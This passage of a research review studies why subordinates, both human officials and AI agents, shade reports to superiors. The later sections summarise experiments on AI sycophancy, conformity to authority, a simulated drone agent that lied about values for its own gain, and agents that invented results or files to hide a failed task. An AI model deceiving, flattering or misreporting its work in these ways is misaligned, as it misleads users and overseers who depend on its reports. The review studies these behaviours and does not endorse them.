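A leaked email archive shows both what subordinates knew and what they told their superiors, which the growth figures can't show. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, studied emails from the propaganda department of a Chinese prefecture, a unit of government between the county and the province. The department monitored online complaints and wrote them up in regular reports, some of which went to the province while others stayed inside the prefecture. Between January and November 2014, it recorded 1,412 complaints and sent 590 of them upward.

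The department was less likely to pass on complaints that accused the prefecture's own government of embezzlement, graft or violence than complaints about matters such as pollution or schools. It also tended to hold back accusations against counties whose officials shared a birthplace or workplace with the prefecture's leaders, and was more likely to pass on accusations against unconnected counties. The prefecture's officials mostly deceived the province by omission, which is hard to punish because every complaint the province received was real. The reports also rated the public mood, almost always as positive. Only 20 rated it negative, and all of those softened the rating with phrases such as "tending toward the negative".

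This evidence comes from one prefecture, and Pan and Chen can't be certain that the emails are genuine, though they think the archive is too large and complicated to be fake. The province may also have learned the rest by telephone or from other agencies. Most of the complaints were still on public websites, where provincial officials could have read them, but they would have had to look for them themselves, a job the province was paying the propaganda department to do.

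### Loyalty and competence in appointments

Evidence on who gets appointed is narrower because most of it comes from China. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) reviews several tests of the trade-off between loyalty and competence.

Two studies of China support Egorov and Sonin's theory. Bai and Zhou studied the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, in which Mao turned on much of his own party, and found that the purges replaced the most competent members of the elite with mediocre people. Mattingly analysed 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army and found that when the regime's main worry shifted from foreign enemies to domestic ones, it appointed more politically loyal officers and fewer with combat experience. The army appointments fit the theory more closely than the purges do, because a ruler who simply enjoyed flattery would promote flatterers whatever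 the threat.

By contrast, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim found that good economic performance helped provincial leaders in post-Mao China win promotion, mainly if they also had connections to someone at the top. They argue that a personal tie makes a capable subordinate safe to promote. Egorov and Sonin instead credit the party's system of rotating and promoting officials with avoiding the trade-off between loyalty and competence. Under either explanation, some regimes seem able to manage the trade-off.

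Shih, Adolph and Liu disagree, at least about the top of the party, where they found that favouritism played a major role in promotions.

Wallace's results complicate this dispute because researchers often measure a provincial leader's competence by his province's reported growth. If leaders inflate growth when promotions are at stake, a link between growth and promotion may partly show that the party rewards people who are good at faking figures. These studies also record who got the job but not what advice they gave, so they can't show whether the loyal general's reports were worse than the experienced one's would have been.

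Outside China, researchers have mostly studied rulers rather than their advisers. Jones and Olken looked at leaders who died unexpectedly in office, because the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the state of the economy. Growth changed after these deaths, and individual leaders did the most harm where nothing constrained them. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) found that when autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, personalist regimes account for the difference. Other dictatorships grew about as fast as democracies. The result held across eight sets of GDP figures and six measures of personalism.

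Blattman and colleagues trace the penalty to some mixture of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. We would expect such a penalty if frightened courtiers ruin decisions, but a well-informed ruler who steals could also cause all three problems. Investors, for example, avoid a ruler who may seize their factories, however good his advisers are.

### How rulers arrange their advisers

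The political scientist Tyler Jost comes closer to measuring advice. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) he asks why states start conflicts that they go on to lose, and looks for the answer in the bodies through which foreign ministries, armies and intelligence services advise a leader. He distinguishes three designs:

- In an integrated system, the agencies have regular access to the leader and can see and criticise what the others tell him.
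- In a siloed system, they have access to him but not to each other's information.
- In a fragmented system, the leader largely shuts them out.

When generals tell an integrated council that the enemy will collapse in a week, diplomats who may know better are present and can challenge the claim. In a siloed system, the same claim reaches the leader unchallenged. Saddam's Iraq was an extreme example of a siloed system.

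Jost compared these designs across countries, using a data set he built, and closely studied decisions in China, India, Pakistan and the United States. Leaders with integrated systems miscalculated less often. Many leaders avoid such systems anyway, because officials who can share information can also unite against them. As in Egorov and Sonin's model, these rulers accept worse advice in return for safety, but they do it by keeping able officials apart rather than hiring less able ones.

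Leaders choose how their advisers are organized, so it is hard to tell whether that organization causes their mistakes. A leader who feels secure can accept an integrated council, and he may also be less tempted to start a risky war to impress his rivals. The case studies help because they can show whether a particular warning existed somewhere in the government and failed to reach the leader.

### What it costs to repair the flow of information

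Rulers know that their subordinates mislead them, and many try to find out more. Each method they use gives something away.

A partly free press can expose officials whom the ruler has no time to watch. But it also shows citizens the ruler's own failures and how many other people are angry. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found that dictatorships with more oil have less media freedom, but that oil makes no difference among democracies. They argue that a ruler without oil needs a working economy, and so needs to know which of his bureaucrats are failing, while a ruler with oil depends less on this information. China has tried a compromise. King, Pan and Roberts found that its censors left criticism of the government online but blocked posts that could help people organise.

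Elections can also inform a ruler. Egorov and Sonin list gathering information and disciplining bureaucrats among the reasons dictators hold them. The ruler would learn most from a fair count, but his opponents could also learn from it how strong they are. If he has local officials fix the result, the vote becomes another figure they want to inflate.

Citizens have little reason to protect corrupt officials, but in the prefecture Pan and Chen studied, petitions and online complaints passed through the officials they accused. By December 2016, the national anti-corruption campaign had not reached any of the prefecture's leaders, including those whom citizens had accused of corruption. Pan and Chen claim that many complaints never get to anyone with the power to act on them, though they don't claim that complaints never work.

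A ruler can also rely on secret services, or set several agencies to watch each other. Egorov and Sonin note that he then has to share power and wealth with these agencies. The agencies also depend on his approval as much as ministers do, so their reports may flatter him too.

### Machine learning and falsified opinion

Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that a computer with data on everything citizens wrote and bought could make an autocrat's information worse, even though it has no career to protect. In an autocracy, the data include what frightened people say in public, minus whatever the censors have removed. A system trained on them will reproduce the official view, which the ruler receives as if it were an independent finding. He bases policy on it, people adjust what they say to the new policies, and the next round of data is no more reliable than the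 last. Democracies also train these systems on biased data, but elections and a free press give them more chances to notice the bias.

In 2021, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained the same kind of language software on two Chinese encyclopaedias, the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia and the censored Baidu Baike. The version trained on Baidu Baike associated "democracy" with more negative words. This shows that censorship can bias language software, but not that such bias has affected any ruler's decisions.

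Much of what a ruler needs to know doesn't depend on what people say. Li Keqiang's electricity and freight figures were a crude example, and night lights are another. A program could combine them with shop sales and mobile phone records to estimate a province's growth without asking the governor. It could also have read the complaints in the prefecture Pan and Chen studied directly from the public websites, without going through the propaganda department. Machine learning could therefore do a lot to correct officials' lies about things other people can see.

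It would help less with opinions. Suppose that 95 percent of loyal citizens praise the ruler online, and that 90 percent of discontented ones do too, out of fear. If 92 percent of all citizens praise him, a program given these rates can calculate that 40 percent are loyal. But if 91 percent of the discontented praise him, the right answer is 25 percent. Another billion posts wouldn't show which rate is correct. For that, the program would need honest answers from some people who believe they won't be punished for them.

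## Experiments on people: power, bad news and flattery

Removing the threat of punishment may not be enough to get people to deliver bad news, because they also withhold it from strangers who have no power over them. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they wanted to rule out every explanation other than the unpleasantness of the news, including any obvious reward or punishment for delivering it. In their experiment, volunteers waiting for another participant learned that this person should phone home about either good or bad news. Volunteers were more likely to mention which kind of news it was when it was good.

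The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) reports a field experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, finders forwarded cards with good news more often than cards with bad news in every city except Madrid. When it was unimportant, the kind of news made no difference. A finder would never meet the recipient, so awkwardness between them can't explain the result.

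Researchers disagree about why people are reluctant to give bad news. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), 330 women gave good or bad news to a close friend or a stranger. They were equally reluctant to give bad news to friends and strangers, and the results best fit the explanation that people want to make a good impression. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, 309 people had good or bad news for someone who contacted them in person, by text message or by email. The medium made no difference, and their reluctance seemed to come more from a private fear of upsetting the recipient than from concern about how they looked. Anonymous reports should therefore help a ruler if his officials are worried about their image, but not if they are afraid of upsetting him.

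These volunteers withheld or delayed bad news, which is milder than lying. A minister who waits a month to report a failed harvest is doing much the same, but one who falsely reports a good harvest probably has a stronger motive.

At work, fear of the boss adds to the reluctance. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, and 34 of them recalled at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss. They most often feared being seen as troublemakers or complainers. Most of them faced nothing worse than a bad reputation. Forty interviews can't show how much information companies lose this way.

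### Power and listening

A superior who does receive an accurate report may still give it too little weight. See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, tested whether power makes this worse. In two of their four studies, participants estimated some quantities and then spent a few minutes writing about a time when they had power or a time when they lacked it. Next they saw another person's estimates and could revise their own. The researchers calculated the weight each participant gave to the advice:

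weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1.

Among 254 adults who guessed the value of coins in jars, those who had written about having power gave an adviser's guess an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking power and 0.26 for those who had written about their recent meals. Remembering power therefore changed the weight more than remembering powerlessness did. Among 126 students who guessed university tuition fees, the weights were 0.19 and 0.25. With those weights, a student who first guessed $30,000 and had an adviser who guessed $40,000 would give a final answer of $31,900 or $32,500.

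The effect of power was small compared with how little everyone listened. Two equally knowledgeable people usually do best to average their guesses, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Averaging means giving the other person's guess a weight of 0.5, and both groups gave it far less.

Only the tuition experiment could show whether power harmed accuracy, since its advice came from real students, some better informed than others. The high-power group's final answers were off by an average of $10,015 and the low-power group's by $8,748. See and colleagues call this difference significant in their discussion, but chance alone would produce one as large about one time in 12. A comparison with simple averaging gives stronger evidence. Averaging every guess with the adviser's would have cut the high-power group's average error by $1,542 and the low-power group's by $498, and chance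 alone would produce a difference that large between the groups about one time in 77.

The high-power groups were more confident but initially no more accurate, and their confidence seems to explain much of their reluctance to revise.

*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) used almost the same method and found much larger effects. In a coin-jar experiment with 132 students, the high-power group gave advice a weight of 0.14 and the low-power group 0.63. That gap of 0.49 is about five times the one See and colleagues found with coin jars. Tost and colleagues offered their students money for accuracy, which should have made them more willing to take good advice.

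The result most relevant to autocrats concerns experts. In an experiment with 199 students, researchers told some participants that their adviser was in the top 5 percent at the task and others that he was average. Low-power participants completely ignored the average adviser in 31 percent of their judgements, but the expert in only 7 percent. High-power participants completely ignored the average adviser more than half the time, and the expert more than half the time too. When the adviser was an expert, they also reported feeling more competitive than low-power participants did. In another experiment, high-power participants did give more weight to experts after the researchers led them to feel cooperative towards their advisers. Unlike the able men whom Xenophon's tyrant feared, the experts in these experiments posed no threat to the participants, except perhaps to their pride.

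Power may also make other people say less. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, Tost, Gino and Larrick report that leaders who felt powerful dominated the conversation, and that their teams then communicated less and performed worse. This happened only when the leader formally held that position.

Readers have reason to be cautious about both papers, which Francesca Gino co-authored. The Harvard Crimson reports that a Harvard Business School investigation found she had committed academic misconduct. According to Poets&Quants (2025), Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025, and she maintains her innocence. Neither paper is among the four in which the blog Data Colada publicly alleged fraud. Many Co-Authors, an online record of where the data in Gino's papers came from, invited all 143 of her co-authors to contribute, but its organisers haven't vetted the answers. See and colleagues, whose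 team didn't include Gino, found smaller effects, which are a safer guide to what a brief sense of power does.

Even their experiments rely on a few minutes of writing about a past event to make participants feel powerful. As a check, they asked participants how powerful the remembered event had made them feel. The answers show that participants recalled the right kind of event, but not that they still felt powerful while revising their guesses.

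The advisers in these experiments also had no reason to flatter. A ruler surrounded by yes-men may be right to discount what he hears, as Hiero did, so ignoring advice may hurt him less than it hurt the students, though he misses the occasional honest warning.

### Flattered chief executives

In a 2011 study, Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern surveyed executives and directors of large American companies about how much they and their colleagues flattered the chief executive and agreed with his opinions, and compared the answers with company records. Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement had a higher opinion of their own judgement and leadership. When their companies did badly, they were less likely to change strategy. The poor results tended to last, and boards became more likely to dismiss these chief executives.

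The study looked at real leaders whose decisions could lose them their jobs, so it is closer to the situation of a flattered ruler than any laboratory experiment. But it relied on surveys and archives, so it can't show that flattery caused the bad decisions. An arrogant chief executive might both encourage flattery and refuse to change course, in which case his decisions would have been just as bad among frank colleagues. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to randomly assign leaders either flatterers or frank advisers.

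### Choices after flattering advice

Researchers can make the same AI adviser more or less flattering by changing its instructions. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited about 1,500 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. Some decisions had correct answers, such as working out a tax bill, while others depended on personal values, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

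Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide without help, chat for a few minutes with an ordinary AI model, or chat with one told to make them feel confident in their leaning. The suggested opening message included which way the person leaned. Participants had about 10,000 of these chats.

The ordinary AI was clearly sycophantic. It agreed with people and flattered them, and 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported what they already wanted to do. To measure the effect of its advice, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned in opposite directions on the same decision. The two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat (a standard deviation measures how much choices usually vary) and about 0.81 apart after a chat with the ordinary AI. The advice had made choices less extreme, although 82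 percent of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite.

The more sycophantic AI raised supporting considerations 77 percent of the time. It left the groups about 1.0 standard deviation apart, a gap statistically indistinguishable from the one with no chat. The extra sycophancy therefore influenced people mainly by cancelling the moderating effect of the ordinary advice.

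Part of that moderating effect may be an artefact. When a decision has only two options, anyone who changes their mind has to move towards the other group, so even random changes bring the groups closer together. For the three tasks of this kind, Conlon and Schwardmann used how sure people were of the right option instead of their choices. The estimated effect fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations.

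Where answers could be checked, the ordinary AI reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, so it doesn't seem to have narrowed the gap there by pushing everyone towards the same wrong answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the points it raised that people had overlooked outweighed its bias. For someone who has already thought of the arguments for his own side, one good argument against it may matter more than several in favour.

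They also compared different kinds of sycophancy and found that the share of supporting arguments best predicted how an AI's advice affected choices, while flattering language predicted it least well. A courtier who flatters the king but mentions the enemy's reserves may do less harm than a blunt one who leaves them out.

### False certainty in a number game

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was only that all three numbers had to be even, though many people would guess that they must go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be correct. An AI supplied the second and third sequences as evidence, and chose them differently for different groups.

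A helpful-looking example can be useless in this game. If someone guesses "up by two" and the AI answers with 8-10-12, the example fits both her guess and the true rule. She becomes more confident without learning whether her guess is right.

Like Chandra and colleagues' simulated listener, a player can reason perfectly and still be misled if she doesn't know that the AI chooses examples to fit her guess. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that such players get no closer to the truth on average, even as they become more confident. Suppose the true rule is "all even", and one in five sequences drawn from it happens to go up by two. Suppose also that 100 people each give "up by two" a 60 percent chance and "all even" 40 percent, so that 60 state the first guess and 40 the second. The 60 people with the wrong guess see an example that fits it, and so do 8 of the other 40. These 68 people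 become 88 percent sure of the wrong rule, while the remaining 32 see an example that rules it out. Average belief in the wrong rule is still 60 percent, although everyone is more confident than before. If the AI had ignored their guesses and drawn examples from the true rule, 80 of the 100 would have seen an example that ruled out the wrong one.

The results largely matched this prediction. Of the people who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 percent found the rule, compared with 8.4 percent of those whose AI was instructed to confirm their guess and 5.9 percent of those who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. Confidence rose by 9.5 points out of 100 with the confirming AI and by 5.4 with the ordinary one, but fell by 56.8 with random sequences. People who used the confirming AI and never found the rule still became 10.5 points more confident.

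Another group used an AI that was told to praise their thinking enthusiastically but was not told which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8 percent found the rule, about twice the rate with the ordinary AI. With roughly 100 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that praise did any extra harm.

### Why the results differ

In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, people with an ordinary chatbot did much worse than people who got random examples. Everyone had an AI, so the experiment can't show whether people with an ordinary chatbot did worse than they would have done alone. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group without a chat, and found that ordinary sycophantic advice was better than none in tasks with correct answers. Both findings could hold in the same task, because biased advice can be better than nothing and still much worse than impartial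 advice.

The tasks also differed. In the number game the AI was the only source of new evidence, so a player shown two sequences that fitted a wrong guess had no way to discover the mistake. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had a full description of each problem, and the AI could explain a tax calculation or raise a point they had missed. More than a third of the considerations it raised went against the participant's leaning.

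The studies' results are more consistent on certainty. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also became surer that they had chosen well after talking to the ordinary AI, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. In the tasks with correct answers, this extra confidence was partly justified because their accuracy improved. The more sycophantic AI raised certainty further but seems to have improved accuracy less, though the difference in accuracy wasn't always statistically clear. This is a weaker form of the false certainty in the number game.

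Flattery is therefore a poor measure of how much an adviser distorts people's decisions. The ordinary AI in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment flattered people in all 30 tasks and still moderated their choices on average. In the number game, an AI could mislead people using only true examples. To find out whether an adviser is doing harm, one has to compare the decisions people make with that adviser to those they make with no adviser or an impartial one.

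### From students to rulers

None of these experiments gave anyone much power. Spending five minutes remembering authority over a younger brother is very different from ruling for 20 years. Decades of power could have a much larger effect, because each year of agreement gives a ruler more reason to trust his own judgement. But he could also learn over that time how often his first impression is wrong. Rulers may also have been overconfident before they gained power, whereas researchers assigned the students to their groups at random.

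See and colleagues' survey of people with real jobs doesn't suggest that the effect grows quickly. They asked 208 incoming business students about their authority at work, including any control over pay and hiring, and asked their co-workers how willing the students were to take advice. Students with more authority got slightly lower ratings, with a simple correlation of −0.09. The relationship became statistically clear only after adjustments, including one for how good a leader the co-workers thought each student was. The students were mostly in their twenties and had bosses of their own.

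The AI advisers also differed from courtiers in having nothing to fear. Even the more sycophantic one raised opposing considerations nearly a quarter of the time, whereas a frightened minister may raise none. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations less moderation. If that trend continued to an adviser who offered only supporting arguments, people who leaned in opposite directions would end up about 0.2 standard deviations further apart than if they had no adviser. This extrapolates well beyond the average conversation in the experiment, but such one-sided advice is closer to what a ruler hears from a cabinet of yes-men.

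## Experiments on AI subordinates: do they shade what they report upward?

Ministers shade their reports because a ruler can punish them. An AI agent may agree too readily even before it has a superior, because its training rewarded answers people liked.

The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their mistakes. In its first post about the problem, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In a second post, it said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had probably weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

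Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But it did well in the standard tests, and users who tried it in a trial liked it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were its only evidence of a problem. It released the model because of the good results, and later called this a mistake. The testers had reported honestly, but their superiors overruled them. The trial was also a poor check, because it measured users' approval, which had helped to make the model flattering.

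OpenAI changed several things at once, so its accounts don't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

### Sycophancy or doubt?

Models newer than GPT-4o also drop their answers when somebody suggests another. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business. After a model picked one of four answers, the researchers suggested a fifth, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose between its own answer and the new one. GPT-5.4 switched to the suggested answer on 7 percent of the economics questions and 20 percent of the business questions. The average for all seven models ranged from 13 percent in economics to 31 percent in medical diagnosis.

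A model might switch because it never had much confidence in its first answer, which would make the switch closer to informational conformity than to flattery. To find out, Guo and colleagues first asked each model every question 50 or 100 times. They measured its uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of attempts in which the model picked a given answer. A model that always picks the same answer scores 0, one that splits evenly between two answers scores 1, and one that splits evenly among four scores 2.

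Uncertainty strongly affected how often some models switched answers. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7 percent of the time when its entropy was zero and 77 percent of the time when it wasn't. But excluding every question on which a model had wavered lowered the average switching rate by only two or three percentage points. In diagnosis, for example, it fell from 31 to 29 percent. Most of these models also switch on questions they otherwise answer the same way every time, so the paper's title suggests a bigger correction than its results support.

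Guo and colleagues call this remaining behaviour "pure sycophancy", but a model that answers consistently may still have good reason to defer to an expert. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a certain kind of question and is right 60 percent of the time, while a senior economist is right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, then when exactly one of them is right, it is the economist six times out of seven. The model should then switch to the economist's answer. In one version of the experiment, the researchers attributed the wrong answer to a doctor or a panel of economists, which generally made models more likely to switch. Some of that switching could be a sensible response to an expert who happened to be wrong.

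The researchers tested only instruction-trained models. Comparing them with the same models before that training would show how much of the switching the training caused.

### A manager who can send work back

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested what happens when one agent has authority over others, which a user who suggests another answer doesn't have. Teams of five AI agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote business reports about gaming laptops, using product listings and customer reviews. In the hierarchical teams, the manager could reject work and order a revision up to twice per report, while in the flat teams it could only comment. Both kinds of team reported on each of 43 laptops, with the same models in the same roles.

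Five AI models scored the reports from 1 to 5. Flat teams averaged 4.72 for usefulness and hierarchical teams 4.62. The gap is 0.42 standard deviations of the differences between paired reports, but less than a tenth of a point on the scale. Two people who compared 20 of the pairs preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices, about what chance would produce.

The difference in wording is clearer and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of quality. The hierarchical teams used 5.0 hedging words, such as "may" and "could", per thousand words, compared with 3.3 for the flat teams. That is 53 percent more, or about two extra hedging words in a typical report.

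The hierarchical teams' extra hedging came from revision. Their first drafts hedged no more than the flat teams' reports. Second drafts, where writers produced them, typically kept 88 percent of the first draft's text but had about two more hedging words per thousand. The writers seem to have softened and qualified their claims without reconsidering the analysis.

The writer agents would have faced no penalty for ignoring the manager, so an instruction was enough to make them comply. In the five-part account of the information problem, by contrast, the superior controls the subordinate's fate.

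But the experiment doesn't show that authority caused the hedging. Only the hierarchical teams' writers revised their reports, so revision itself could be the cause. A colleague with no authority who asked for a second draft might have got the same result, and Agachan and colleagues list that comparison among the experiments still to do. The hedging may also have been justified, because some laptops had only five customer reviews and a first draft that drew firm conclusions from so few probably needed some qualifications. Accuracy on the product specifications doesn't settle this, since both kinds of team got nearly all of them right.

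If the first drafts were justified, the manager lost information because it received a vaguer version of what the writer had already told it. This differs from a ruler whose yes-men give him the conclusion he wants, since the manager had no opinion about the laptops.

### Whose opinion moves an agent

In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) gave models the role of a senior associate at an audit firm who must estimate how much a client should set aside for expected losses. In one case, the client had set aside $850,000 for customers who wouldn't pay, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million. After the model gave its estimate, someone told it that the figure was too high or too low, without giving a reason. That person was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer.

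Wang tested eight current and recent models, three of them at more than one level of step-by-step reasoning, which made 12 settings. The partner's unexplained objection moved the average estimate significantly in nine of the 12, compared with a neutral request to confirm it. The size of the effect varied enormously:

| Model | Extra movement after the partner's objection, as a share of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's | In the $1.1 million case |
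|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.4% (could be chance) | $15,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.7% | $52,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1% | $265,000 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 66.9% | $736,000 |

The dollar figures apply each model's average to a single case, so they are only illustrations.

Rank explained only part of this. The partner moved some models more than the colleague did, but for Opus and most of the GPT-6 settings Wang couldn't distinguish their effects. The reviewer from another firm had no authority over the associate, yet never moved an estimate significantly less than the colleague did. The client's finance chief had much less influence. When he said the estimate was too high, Opus, Sonnet and the GPT-6 models never lowered it, while Claude Haiku 5.5 lowered it about a third of the time. Wang concludes that models distinguish people with a stake in the answer from people without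 one.

That sensible distinction makes the yielding look less like a courtier's. A professional with nothing to gain may have noticed something, so his disagreement is some evidence, though weak, even if he gives no reason. Wang's cases have no correct answer, so the results can't show whether the revised estimates were better or worse.

In some trials, the partner remarked that promotions were coming and the associate was the front runner, or the finance chief mentioned a job opening at the client. Neither hint increased yielding in any setting, although both should have if the models behaved like ambitious employees. Compared with an irrelevant remark of similar length, the hints reduced movement by 5.8 percent of the gap. They also made the models much more likely to refer the matter to someone senior and to describe the remark as a threat to their independence.

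The models may have recognised a textbook ethics problem. Both hints also praised the associate. An earlier version of the irrelevant remark implied that the partner approved of the work, and it also reduced yielding. But there is no sign here that the prospect of a reward makes an agent more compliant.

Some of the models also yielded in a different direction from flattering courtiers, who tell a ruler that the harvest is good. The GPT-6 models and Opus almost never moved towards the client's more comfortable figure, whoever asked, but they sometimes raised their estimates when somebody called them too low. A partner who relied on these models would be more likely to end up too cautious, at least if he only ever asked whether an estimate was too low. Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma moved both ways.

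When a model changed its estimate, its written explanation usually worked out the new figure again from the case materials, and only a minority of explanations mentioned the person who had objected. A later reader of the file would see the partner's view and what looked like an independent calculation supporting it. Prendergast's boss makes the same mistake when she averages her own estimate with a report that already reflects it.

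### Does rank matter at all?

Status labels can make one copy of a model defer more than another. In the master's thesis *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, rate how positive a film review was. Each then saw the other's rating and could change its own. When Barkett described one copy as a senior expert and team leader and the other as a junior trainee, the junior moved towards the senior's rating in 59 percent of trials and the senior moved towards the junior's in 24 percent. With equal labels, both rates were a little over 40 percent.

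The wording of the label mattered. In a pilot, Barkett gave the copies different credentials and experience, and the gap between them was only 6 points, small enough to be chance. In the labels that worked, Barkett also specified whose judgement should count for more. The junior copy may therefore have been following an instruction about how to weigh two opinions rather than deferring to rank.

The labels made little apparent difference when Barkett paired GPT-4.1 nano with an older, weaker model and called the weaker one senior. Each model moved towards the other about three-quarters of the time. Barkett takes this as a sign that differences in ability outweigh status. But the stronger model also moved towards the weaker one about three-quarters of the time when their labels were equal, which doesn't fit deference to ability. Two copies of the same model may often give the same rating, leaving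 neither anything to move towards. Different models probably disagree more often, which alone could raise both rates.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against rank as the cause of agents' silence. Groups of 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a return to the office five days a week. The researcher gave 16 agents in each group private reasons to oppose it. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 percent of these opponents did not object in the discussion. Their silence hardly depended on who supported the policy. Average conformity was between 80 and 88 percent at all five levels of authority, and was highest at the weakest level, where a few peers had casually mentioned the idea.

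This counts against the idea that AI agents flatter powerful superiors in particular. If agents go along with a casual remark as readily as with an order from the chief executive, the cause is a general readiness to agree, and flattening the hierarchy won't remove that readiness.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The prompt that gave opponents their opinions also included a request to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so agreeing was partly obedience to the researcher. Without that request and without a description of what others seemed to think, conformity was still between 52 and 92 percent. But every version still described who had endorsed the policy, so no group discussed it without some social pressure. Neutral statements also counted as conforming, which is a fair way to measure silence, but they shouldn't count as false support.

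After two rounds of discussion, the researcher inserted a message from a dissenter who admitted to serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. For seven of the eight models, opposition rose sharply in no more than 26 percent of the discussions. If this holds in working teams, a single honest agent won't do much to get the others to speak up.

Authority does seem to matter more when an agent's status affects how others treat its view. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated group decisions in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. They found that once one agent carried a sign of authority, agents later in the chain consistently dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted that agent's view instead.

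These findings are easier to reconcile if models respond to what a message implies about whose view should prevail, and much less to rank itself. Barkett's label explicitly gave priority to the senior copy's judgement. An audit partner and an outside reviewer both have professional reasons to be right. YS's casual peers and chief executives, by contrast, both support a policy that nobody in the discussion has yet opposed, so rank gives an agent little extra reason to agree. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and the experiments used different models and tasks.

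### Agents that send false reports

Agents can also report things they have good reason to know are false. In another of Huang and colleagues' simulations, two drones explored a grid in which each square was worth between −1 and 2 points. One drone could see the whole map. In each round a coordinator gave this drone four squares, and the drone told the second one what each was worth. The second drone chose first. The researchers instructed both to maximise the team's score and, after that, their own.

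The first drone gave a false value in 72 of 128 cases, including at least one in each of the eight runs. In the opening round of one run, the squares were worth 0, 1, 2 and −1. The first drone reported the 2 as a 0 and the 1 as a 2. The second drone took the square worth 1, which left the square worth 2 for the first drone.

The team still got three points, the most it could have earned in that round, so the lie changed only which drone got the larger share. The researchers had given the first drone a reason to lie and its partner no way to check its reports. As in Che, Dessein and Kartik's model of advice, a small conflict of interest was enough to distort the report. But in the last round of the same run, the first drone reported a square worth −1 as worth 1, which served no purpose because its partner already had a better offer. Some of the 72 may therefore be mistakes.

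These lies also went to a partner. The coordinator had chosen the squares and already knew their value. The simulation therefore shows that an agent will misreport for its own benefit, but not that it will tell a superior what the superior hopes to hear.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes experiments in which agents couldn't complete a task as asked, for example because a tool was broken. Agents often guessed the result, used a different source or made up a file, without mentioning the problem. Anyone who assigns a task presumably hopes it will succeed, so these false reports of success resemble a governor's false harvest figure. But an agent that learned in training to produce something that looks finished would do the same for a user who expected it to fail. To tell whether agents are responding to the user's hopes or just repeating a habit from training, researchers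 would have to vary what the user expects.

### From yielding to shading

Most of these experiments measure what an agent does after somebody disagrees with it. A yes-man usually adjusts his first report to match his superior's opinion, so the superior never learns of any disagreement. Testing whether AI agents do the same requires a record of what the agent found, a superior whose opinion the agent knows before it reports, and a report to that superior.

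| Experiment | Record of the agent's own view | Did the agent know the other side's view before it first reported? | Who received the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Repeated answers | No | A user |
| Agachan and colleagues | First draft | No | A manager |
| Wang | First estimate | It knew the audit team's figure, but this never varied separately from the evidence | An audit partner and others |
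| Barkett | First rating | No | Another copy, sometimes labelled senior |
| YS | An opinion assigned by the researcher | Yes | A group |
| Huang and colleagues (drones) | True values of the squares | There was no view to match | A fellow agent |

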